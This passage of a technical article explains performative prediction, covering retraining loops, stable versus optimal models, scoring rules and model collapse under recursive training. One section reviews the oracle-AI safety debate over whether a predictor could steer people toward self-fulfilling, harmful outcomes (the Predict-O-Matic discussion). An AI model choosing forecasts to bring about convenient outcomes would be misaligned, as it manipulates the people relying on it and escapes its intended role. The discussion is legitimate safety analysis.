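The penalised loop recovers the ranking of the videos and the ratio between them, but not the number of minutes. A's merit is 8 minutes and the model predicts 2. Because the prediction brings in viewers, people watch A for 8 + 3·2 = 14 minutes, seven times what the model predicts. So Hardt claims only that retraining finds the signal's direction, which is enough for a platform that needs to order videos but not for a bank that needs to know how many borrowers will default.

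The limit is also not performatively stable in the original sense, since it minimises a penalised loss. Without the penalty, the fixed point is αs/(1 − b), or minus half the signal. It predicts −4 minutes for A and −2 for B, which is impossible and ranks the worse video first. The arithmetic is consistent (8 − 3·4 = −4), but nobody would want this model, so the penalty does no harm by removing it. In other problems it could. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding a penalty just to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

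A developer who wants the actual minutes can calculate them from two retrainings, a procedure that Hardt calls two-step decoding. Each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the previous one, so multiplying the ratio of successive changes by 1 + δ gives *b*. A's predictions go 0, 1.143, 1.633. The changes are 1.143 and 0.490, their ratio is 3/7, and 1 + δ = 7, so b = 3. The merit is then 7 × 1.143 − 3 × 0 = 8. This works even when the predictions diverge, as the unpenalised predictions 0, 8, 32 also give b = 3 and a merit of 8. But the method assumes unlimited data and feedback that stays the same from round to round. If the audience's response changes, the ratio no longer gives *b*.

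Hardt also lets the feedback differ between videos, which can make even the ranking wrong. Suppose B has a clickbait title, so its feedback strength is 6 while A's is still 3. With δ = 6, the loop settles at 8/(7 − 3) = 2 for A and 4/(7 − 6) = 4 for B, so the worse video ranks first. A penalty above 8 restores the right order, because it shrinks the predictions until they hardly influence anyone. This works only if viewers or the platform react to the size of a prediction. A platform that shows the highest-scoring video first would behave the same if every score were a hundred times smaller.

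### Keeping only the direction

For systems where only the relative size of predictions matters, Hardt proposes normalisation. After each retraining, the developer rescales the predictions to a fixed length of 1 before deploying them. With two videos, the predictions form an arrow in a plane, with A's score on one axis and B's on the other. Rescaling changes the arrow's length but not its direction. The angle φ between this arrow and the signal's arrow measures how wrong the proportions are. At φ = 0, the model scores A exactly twice as high as B.

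Retraining produces a new arrow equal to α times the signal's arrow plus *b* times the deployed one, taking both to have length 1. The new arrow has a component α + b·cos φ along the signal and b·sin φ across it. The model's own influence contributes to both components in the old proportions, while the signal adds only to the component along it, so the arrow turns towards the signal. Because the developer resets the length each time, the old error can't build up. Hardt proves that

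tan(φ/2) after a round ≤ b/(α + b) × tan(φ/2) before it,

for every positive α and every *b* of zero or more. The only start that fails is an arrow pointing exactly opposite to the signal.

With α = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the tangent of the half-angle shrinks to at most 0.9 times its previous value each round, so a model that starts at right angles to the signal comes within 10 degrees of it in at most 24 rounds. These values match Hardt's example, in which clicks are 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to the quality of the item. Because b is below 1, ordinary retraining would also converge, at the same rate of 0.9. Normalisation matters when the feedback is stronger. With b = 9 and α still 0.1, ordinary retraining diverges, while the normalised loop converges with a guaranteed factor of 0.989. Coming within 10 degrees could then take 221 rounds, which is more than four years for a platform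 that retrains every week.

These results rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail in a real system:

- A stable signal exists. If the outcome is nothing but an echo of the prediction, there is nothing for the loop to find. The signal may also be something other than quality, since anything in people's responses that the model doesn't affect counts, including their prejudices.
- The feedback is affine, meaning that the outcome is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the prediction. Hardt shows that this can hold on a transformed scale, for instance when the log-odds of a click, and not its probability, respond in proportion. A cutoff breaks it.
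- All models share the same support. Deployment may change how often each kind of case appears in the data, but it can't make any kind disappear. A recommender that never shows a video violates this condition.

The guarantee for arbitrarily strong feedback assumes that the loop amplifies every pattern of predictions equally. Hardt's more general theorem lets amplification vary between patterns, provided that the feedback doesn't mix the signal with other patterns. The guarantee then requires the amplification of every other pattern to stay below α plus the amplification of the signal. If α = 1 and the loop amplifies the signal by 3 but clickbait by 5, a small error in the clickbait pattern grows by about a quarter each round. This could plausibly happen in a recommender, because sensational videos may respond more to promotion than good ones do.

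Hardt also applies the stable-signal idea to language models, with fresh human text as the signal.

### Stability for a mixture of models

Anagnostides and colleagues show that without a stable signal or affine feedback, even cleverer methods than retraining are unlikely to find a stable model in general. They prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even one approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with many players, a problem for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Finding a stable model remains as hard when the loss is squared error and the data reacts linearly. Linear equations solve the example of the two videos, but the parameters in the hard examples have to lie between fixed limits, and when there are many parameters, it is difficult to work out which of them sit at a limit.

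In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (February 2026), Farina and Perdomo avoided this obstacle by seeking a stable mixture of models. The developer draws a model from the mixture at random for each decision, and the person affected responds to that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the resulting data. The approach allows any distribution map, including one with cutoffs.

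Farina and Perdomo's proof uses online learning, in which a learner picks a model each round, sees a data point and incurs a loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing the model. Standard algorithms such as gradient descent with shrinking steps are no-regret. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal-weight mixture of its T models is stable up to an error of regret/T.

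1. Let the data point in each round be a random draw from the data that the current model brings about. A no-regret algorithm copes with an adversary that reacts to its choices, so it can also cope with people who do.
2. Compare the T models with any fixed rival on these data points. By the definition of regret, the models' average loss exceeds the rival's by at most regret/T.
3. Each data point is a fair sample of what its model brings about, so the luck in the draws cancels on average. The same bound therefore holds for the mixture's expected loss.

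The school in the earlier example helps every pupil with a predicted risk of at least 1/2, and its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 when it retrains on only the latest data. If it instead retrains on all its records so far, which is a no-regret algorithm for squared error, its predictions go 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. About half the pupils in the records fail and half pass, and no fixed prediction fits them better than 1/2. No single stable model exists for this school, but the mixture of all these models approaches stability.

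A mixture is a weaker result than a stable model. The latest model in the sequence may not be stable, and the school would have to assign models to pupils at random, so two identical pupils could be treated differently. Online platforms already assign users at random in A/B tests, but a school or a court would find this harder to justify.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. In a self-fulfilling loop, however, the stable state can be where the runaway ends. The earlier loop with a = 1, b = 1.5 and predictions limited to between −10 and 10 is an example. Starting from 0, retraining on the newest data reaches 10 in five rounds. Retraining on all data so far takes 28 rounds, but it also reaches 10 and stays there, because no permitted prediction fits the data better. The theorem requires a bounded range of models, and in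 this example that bound stops the loop.

The guarantee extends to several learners if each runs a no-regret algorithm, and it can hold even when the dynamics are chaotic. In the chaotic example, each update changes the log-odds of p by −15(p − 0.7). Because the log-odds stay bounded, the deviations of p from 0.7 nearly cancel over many updates, so the average of p tends to 0.7 even though p itself never settles.

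The number of models a developer has to deploy may matter more than the amount of data. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/τ² deployments to come within τ of stability, or about 10,000 for τ = 0.01. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo reduce this to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and the same τ, that is about 46, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Each deployment reveals the gradient of the loss on the resulting data, which is enough to eliminate a fixed fraction of the remaining rival models. Once few enough rivals remain, the developer can calculate the weights of the mixture of models without further deployments.

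The follow-up also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the loss meets the conditions of the weak-influence theorem, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture that this method finds gives a single stable model. This holds even when εβ/γ equals 1, where ordinary retraining may alternate forever.

Both papers by Farina and Perdomo assume a convex loss, and the follow-up shows that this assumption is necessary. It constructs a loop with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is concave in θ, where for every possible mixture some single model does better by at least 1/4. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not cover randomising between versions of a language model.

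## Is a stable model a good model?

A fixed point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, but it isn't necessarily a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated on the data that results from using it. A model can also be good by a standard outside the loop, such as how many patients survive when doctors rely on it. A model can be stable, performatively optimal or good by an outside standard without being either of the other two.

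### Why the coin's best model is not its stable one

In the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining settles at θ = 0.2667, where, for X = +1, the predicted chance of heads, 0.5 + θ, equals the actual chance, 0.5 + μ + εθ. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4 here.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Average squared error |
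|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Stable | 0.2667 | 0.7667 | 0.7667 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

The stable model forecasts the chance of heads exactly, but its average squared error is larger than that of the optimal model, which overstates the chance by ten percentage points. If a coin lands heads with probability q, a perfect forecast has an average squared error of q(1 − q) because the coin is random, and any other forecast adds the square of its difference from q. Raising θ from 0.2667 to 0.4 makes the coin more predictable, which lowers q(1 − q) from 0.179 to 0.16. The optimal model's overstatement adds 0.01, so its total error is 0.17, compared with 0.179 for the stable model.

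The sum of the two parts is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The expected loss, including the model's effect on the coin, has zero slope at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Retraining doesn't find this point, because each round fits the latest flips without accounting for that effect. If a developer deployed θ = 0.4 and then retrained, the next two models would be 0.3 and 0.275, and further rounds would approach the stable point, 0.2667.

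In the watch-time loop, the stable and optimal models coincide as long as the prediction changes only the average viewing time and not how widely individual times scatter around it. The prediction then can't make viewers more predictable, so the model that gets the average right has the lowest loss. This holds even at b = 3, where the stable and optimal model is useless because it predicts negative watch times.

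The school that helps every pupil with a predicted risk of at least 1/2 has no stable prediction, but its optimal prediction is 1/2. All pupils then get help and pass, and the squared error is 1/4. With any lower prediction, nobody gets help and everyone fails, which makes the error larger than 1/4. With any higher prediction, all pupils still pass, but the prediction is further from the actual risk of 0.

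Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on its own data and seeing whether it changes, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would itself bring about.

### How far apart can they be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, every stable model lies within

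2·L_z·ε/γ

of every performative optimum. L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The bound follows from comparing the two models on each other's data. Let d be the distance between them.

1. On the data that the stable model brings about, the stable model has the lowest loss. Strong convexity means that the optimal model's loss on this data is higher by at least (γ/2)d².
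2. On its own data, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable model does on its own. So moving the optimal model from its own data to the stable model's data must raise its loss by at least (γ/2)d².
3. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the move can raise the loss by at most L_z·εd. Therefore (γ/2)d² is at most L_z·εd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

For the coin, γ is 2. If θ stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so that every prediction is a probability, L_z is 1. The bound is then 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.133.

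The bound is less reassuring when L_z is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a loop whose only stable model is the worst model available. The data is a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²,

which rewards the model when θ and z are large and have the same sign, and penalises a large θ. Retraining holds z at εθ(t) and finds the lowest point of the loss, where the slope −βεθ(t) + γθ is zero. This gives

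θ(t+1) = (εβ/γ)·θ(t),

so retraining converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. To get the performative risk, one replaces z with εθ:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)·θ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model. For any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges reliably to the model with the highest risk.

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, a loop that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, approaching the stable model at θ = 0. Every retraining makes the deployed model worse, with its performative risk rising from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends, with a risk of −25. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 15 here, which rules nothing out because every permitted model is within 10 of 0.

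The loss in this example is artificial, and most loops probably give much better results. But the example shows that convergence is not in itself a sign of quality. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether outsiders would find them reasonable.

They also prove that γ/(2β) is a threshold more generally. When the feedback is weaker than this, and a further condition holds on how the data of two models compares with the data of a blend of them, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a developer can find the optimum by trying out models and moving towards the better ones. For some kinds of feedback, the risk is bowl-shaped at any strength. They propose a quicker method for these cases, which estimates how the data responds to the model and then minimises the risk implied by that estimate.

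### Accurate forecasts of a bad outcome

The model with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the one people want. Suppose doctors stop aggressive treatment when a patient's predicted chance of survival is below 20%. In one group of patients, 40% survive with the treatment and 10% without it. If the first model predicts 15% for this group, the doctors stop the treatment, 10% survive, and the next model predicts 10%. If the first model predicts 30%, the doctors continue the treatment, 40% survive, and the next model predicts 40%. Both final models are stable and predict the survival rate exactly, but more patients survive under the second.

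The model that predicts 10% survival has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the model that predicts 40%, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. The first model is therefore the performative optimum, although 30 more patients in every hundred die under it, and a hospital that compared the two models by their accuracy in use would wrongly choose it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

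f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error | After a small disturbance, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | returns |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | moves away |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | returns |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | moves to 90% |

Three forecasts are accurate, and the two attracting ones have the same error, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive. Which of the two retraining reaches depends on the first forecast. Starting at 59% leads to 10%, and starting at 61% leads to 90%.

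The forecast with the lowest squared error isn't accurate. Predicting a run with certainty raises the chance of one to 94.6%, and the error falls to 0.054. Squared error and cross-entropy both correspond to proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters most, on average, for reporting what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when it does, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations of 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

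For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. These rules must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. For the bank, that means 10% or 90%, depending on the rule. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, although under squared error, for example, the best forecast is still nearly accurate when it has little influence on the outcome.

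### Would a predictor seek out convenient outcomes?

Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in such forecasts because of an AI safety proposal called oracle AI, a system that answers questions about the world but doesn't act in it. In 2019, AI safety researchers debated online whether such a system would be harmless, partly in response to Abram Demski's story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic.

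1. People act on the predictor's answers, so the answers help to cause the outcomes.
2. An answer is accurate only if it is still true after people have acted on it. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* concludes that a predictor powerful enough to model the effects of its own answers must give a fixed point in order to be accurate.
3. Some questions have several fixed points, and some of them are much worse for people than others.
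4. Training rewards accuracy, and a bad fixed point can be as accurate as a good one.
5. A predictor can therefore have a perfect record while it brings about bad outcomes, and training may even push it towards them.

The first premise is true of any forecaster that people listen to. The second is true of accuracy but not of low loss, as the bank run shows. The third depends on how strongly predictions influence outcomes, since a retraining map that is a contraction has only one fixed point. Even a single fixed point can be far from the outcome that would have occurred without any prediction. In the linear loop with a = 0.02 and b = 0.99, the only fixed point is 2, a hundred times that outcome. The fourth premise, if anything, gives training too much credit, because common losses favour whichever outcome is easier to predict.

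*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) objects to the idea that training would push a predictor towards such outcomes. Ordinary training fits a model to past situations and what followed them. It doesn't account for how the world will react to the model's next answer, and the model can't use that answer as an input before producing it. A stock analyst may check whether publishing a forecast would move the price and make the forecast false, but someone would have to build that step into a model. Such a learner is often called myopic because it takes outcomes as given.

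In the comments on the post, Lukas Finnveden replied that this depends on how the training works. If the machine makes predictions about the real future and its developers compute the loss from what happens, training favours versions whose predictions come true, even when the predictions themselves caused the outcome. John_Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and was not the design he had in mind.

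In the coin example, a developer who fits θ to the recorded flips ends at 0.2667, even when the model influenced those flips. If the developer instead deploys several values of θ and keeps the one with the smallest error in use, the loop moves towards 0.4, because the developer judges each value on flips that it influenced. So a myopic training method does not keep the loop at 0.2667 if another part of the process selects models by results they helped to cause. Companies select models this way when they use A/B tests to choose between versions.

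Demski argued in the same discussion that a system can end up at a convenient fixed point even if no part of it searches for one. For example, a person might often do what a machine predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new regularities, and its predictions then work even better as suggestions. This process moves the person and the machine towards a fixed point.

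Vanessa Kosoy gave a numerical version. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, estimates how often A occurs, and predicts A with that frequency. When it predicts A with probability p, A occurs with probability 0.99p, so the estimate falls and the machine eventually always predicts B. It ends up at B only because predicting B is slightly more self-fulfilling than predicting A.

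The argument is correct in the limit, but the drift would be too slow to notice in practice. If the machine learned only from its latest data, p would halve about every 69 rounds. But Kosoy's machine learns from its entire record, which has to become about 10³⁰ times as long for p to halve. The drift would be much faster if A came true only half the time after a prediction of A, because p would then halve each time the record became four times as long.

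John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes another route. A machine might learn from its record that its predictions usually come true, without understanding why. That belief could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies if the machine sometimes works out later events before earlier ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider the myopic learner the safer design. Its predictions are fixed points, and which one it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting model, not on a search for the best score. This answers the worry about steering well, but not the worry about bad outcomes. In the hospital example, a myopic learner won't search for the 10% forecast. But if it starts from the records of a hospital that has already given up on these patients, it begins at 10% and stays there, and the forecast's accuracy gives nobody a reason to re-examine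 it.

One response is to use such a predictor only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point, which requires knowing a good deal about how people will react. Another, which Oesterheld and colleagues attribute to earlier work on oracles, is to ask about a world that the prediction can't influence. The hospital could do something similar by treating a few randomly chosen patients whatever the model predicts. About 40% of them would survive, and the records would show that the treatment works. A newspaper can't do this with a bank run, because there is only one bank and all its depositors can read the same forecast.

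## What happens when each generation is trained only on its predecessor's output?

In the replace regime, the developer samples a dataset from the current model and trains the next model on that dataset alone. At the population level, as the tea-and-coffee example showed, the model doesn't change from one generation to the next, so every model is a neutral fixed point. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) prove this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* by splitting the successor's loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the predecessor's text, a measure of its unpredictability, which the successor can't change. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the two models' distributions match, so the best successor is an exact copy of its predecessor.

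When each generation is trained only on its predecessor's output, the model changes only through errors. These errors come from finite samples, from networks that fit the samples imperfectly, and from sampling settings that alter the model's probabilities.

### How words disappear

If the developer draws ten continuations each round, the share of "tea" stays at 70% on average across many loops. In any single loop, the share fluctuates until a sample contains only "tea" or only "coffee", and from then on it stays fixed. Loops end with only "tea" in 70% of cases and only "coffee" in 30%.

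One measure of the remaining variety is the chance that two random continuations differ, which starts at 0.42. Zenil and colleagues show that each round reduces its expected value by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of draws per round. After ten rounds, the expected value is 0.15 with ten draws per round and 0.416 with a thousand.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word survives. The table applies the paper's formula, which gives an upper limit on the chance that the word has vanished. For rare words, this limit is close to the true value.

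| Occurrences in the original data | Vanished after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original data. The total size of the dataset hardly matters, so a larger corpus doesn't protect a word that appears in it only once.

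Suresh and colleagues proved this for single-word frequencies. They then tested it on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They started from Wikipedia text and sampled a million tokens (words or word fragments) per generation. The formula also matched the losses in models that used several preceding words. A neural network applies what it learns in one context to others, so it may keep some rare phrases that an n-gram model would lose.

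### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. For example, the model might be a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Each round, the developer draws n numbers from the current curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and uses those estimates for the next curve.

Maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy training, picks the curve under which the sample is most probable. Its variance estimate is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. The numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

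σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^t.

With n = 100, it falls to 0.99^100, or about 37% of its original value, after 100 rounds.

Dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays at σ² forever. But the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and gains and losses don't cancel under multiplication. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, a loop that got one of each would keep only 0.75 of its variance. Each round adds a random amount to the logarithm of the variance, and this amount averages about −1/(n − 1), so the logarithm drifts downwards without limit. The average over all loops stays at σ² only because a few loops end up with enormous variances.

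For n = 100, the variance, as a share of its starting value, changes as follows. The median is the value that half of the loops exceed.

| Rounds | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, median | Unbiased, average | Unbiased, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 1 | 0.00004 |

With the unbiased estimator, about a quarter of the loops have more variance after 100 rounds than they started with, but only about 1% do after 1,000 rounds. Correcting the bias therefore delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) describes a way to reduce estimator bias in deep generative models. Reducing the bias also slowed their decline.

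The mean also moves by a random step each round. The step has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the current variance, so the steps get smaller as the curve narrows. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared steps add up to exactly the original σ². The loop ends up producing a single number, typically about as far from the original mean as one random draw from the original data. With finite samples, only curves of zero width are fixed points, although every curve is one when the data are unlimited.

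These losses can take a very long time. Suresh and colleagues prove that the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds s after k rounds is at most (σ/s)·e^(−k/(4n − 1)). For n = 100 samples per round, this guarantees with 99% probability that the standard deviation is below 1% of its original value after about 3,700 rounds. With a million samples per round, the same guarantee takes about 37 million rounds. Sampling noise can delete rare items within a few generations, but it can't explain why a model trained on a large dataset would break down entirely in ten generations.

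### The experiments that made collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set until the models misrepresent reality. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variance.

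In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, producing a dataset of the same size. The next generation trained on that dataset, and each later generation trained on its predecessor's output in the same way. The researchers ran the experiment five times and measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose from 20 to 28 when later generations trained on none of the original data.

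That is a clear loss, but OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the models still learned most of the task from generated data. The text they wrote deteriorated more. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The sampling method makes these results hard to interpret. The models generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours likely text. The paper's theory assumes ordinary random sampling, so the experiment doesn't test it. To check whether repetition caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity then doubled compared with the original. But the penalty also distorts the output, because it pushes the model towards continuations to which it assigns low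 probability.

Real data still had a small influence on the loop, because the base model for each generation was the one that did best on real validation text. According to the paper, the collapse could have been more pronounced without this step.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first released in 2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues compared image models trained on earlier models' outputs with no real images, with the same real images in every generation, or with fresh real images in each generation. The loops also differed in whether the developer sampled in a way that sacrifices diversity for quality. Quality was measured as precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and diversity as recall, roughly the share of the variety in real images that the generated images cover. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough fresh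 real data in each generation, quality or diversity progressively declines, and that the effect is appreciable within a few generations. They call this Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spreads when cattle eat the remains of infected cattle.

In both experiments the decline appeared much sooner than the Gaussian calculation suggests. Shumailov and colleagues name two other kinds of error that can compound. A model family may be unable to represent the data, as when a single Gaussian is fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, this error would do damage only in the first generation, because the second would fit a Gaussian to Gaussian data. The training procedure can also have systematic biases, which recur in every generation even with unlimited data.

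### Sampling temperature

The clearest example of a systematic error comes from the sampling temperature T. This setting raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours likely words, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analyse how temperature changes the gap between the likeliest and least likely outputs in a closed loop in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*.

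With two options, temperature multiplies the log-odds of "tea" by 1/T. At the population level, the next model learns the result exactly, so the feedback strength *b* for the log-odds is 1/T, and *a* = 0.

| T | Round 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 71.9% | 80.8% | 91.9% | 99.9% | always "tea" |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | never moves |
| 1.1 | 70% | 68.4% | 62.9% | 58.1% | 53.1% | 50% |

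At T = 0.9, the even split is an unstable fixed point, while 0% and 100% "tea" are stable ones. A model that starts at 51% "tea" approaches 100%, and one that starts at 49% approaches 0%. At T = 1.1, every model that gives both words some probability moves toward the even split, and with a large vocabulary such a loop leads to random words. Only T = 1 leaves every model unchanged. Even at T = 0.99, a 70% share of "tea" grows to 91% after 100 rounds, without any sampling noise.

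Beam search resembles sampling at a low temperature, because it also concentrates on likely text. This is probably one reason the language models in the *Nature* experiment declined so quickly. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned high probability. But later generations also produced more text that the original model would never have produced, which a low temperature alone doesn't explain.

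### Diffusion models drift towards noise

Image generators often have a different kind of systematic error. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers usually stop slightly before the end, at a time t₀, because the last part of the calculation is numerically unstable, so each image keeps a trace of noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows how this leftover noise affects a retraining loop with no other source of error.

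Stopping early, at time t₀, has the same effect as shrinking each image by a factor e^(−t₀/2) and adding noise with variance 1 − e^(−t₀). If each generation trains only on its predecessor's images, k rounds amount to stopping at k·t₀ in a single round. As k grows, the images fade into standard Gaussian noise, which is an attracting fixed point. The variance doesn't fall to zero here, unlike in the refitted Gaussian. Khelifa and colleagues prove that when some of the data is fresh, the loop converges to a blend of copies of the real data, each noisier than the last.

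When each generation is trained only on its predecessor's output, fine structure disappears first. The distribution can be split into components of different degree, where low degrees describe the average and overall spread, and high degrees describe details such as separate humps and tails. Each round multiplies a component of degree d by e^(−d·t₀/2). With t₀ = 0.1, a component of degree 1 still has 61% of its strength after ten rounds, while one of degree 10 has less than 1%. At the same t₀, two humps centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, remain distinct for 15 rounds and merge in the 16th.

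Khelifa and colleagues suggest stopping a little later, at a smaller t₀, in each new generation. If every round includes some fresh data, the accumulated error vanishes as long as t₀ shrinks to zero, however slowly. In a pure loop, the noise from all the rounds adds up, so t₀ must shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. If t₀ falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total grows without limit and the images still turn to noise, but if it falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total stays finite.

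Khelifa and colleagues also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for eight generations with between 10% and 90% fresh data. The models settled near the predicted limit, but the generated images lost fine detail, especially when little of the data was fresh. Early stopping can't be the cause because it adds grain instead of blur. They attribute the blur to errors in the trained networks, a second source of drift that their theory doesn't cover.

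A loop like this can still converge to something useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* models a chain of learners in which each learns a language from the previous one's output, a set-up researchers use to study how languages acquire structure. The paper predicts that the chain can settle on a structured dataset that lets learners work out new combinations from familiar parts. In this model, training systematically favors regularity. The result holds for a simplified type of network and would need to be extended to nonlinear networks before we could conclude much about language models from it.

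### Warning signs before the scores drop

If a retraining loop loses rare content first, average scores may miss the early damage because common text dominates them. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tested this by tracking the entropy of each generation's predictions on a fixed set of texts. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The table shows a run on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

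| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.48 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.12 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity on real text | 30.9 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 50.1 | 74.7 | 208.0 |

For two generations, the models predicted real text better while their entropy was already falling. A developer looking only at perplexity would have concluded that the loop was helping. By the tenth generation, perplexity was almost seven times its starting value.

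Zhang also ran five loops on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. In the median run, entropy fell to half its starting value in generation 4, and perplexity reached five times its minimum in generation 6. The entropy drop came two generations earlier partly because of the chosen thresholds, since a fivefold rise in perplexity is a very late sign of trouble. Zhang writes that entropy crossed its threshold first in all five runs, but the quartiles in the same paragraph imply that both thresholds were reached in the same generation in at least one run. The loops weren't entirely closed, since synthetic data made up about 89% of the training mix on average.

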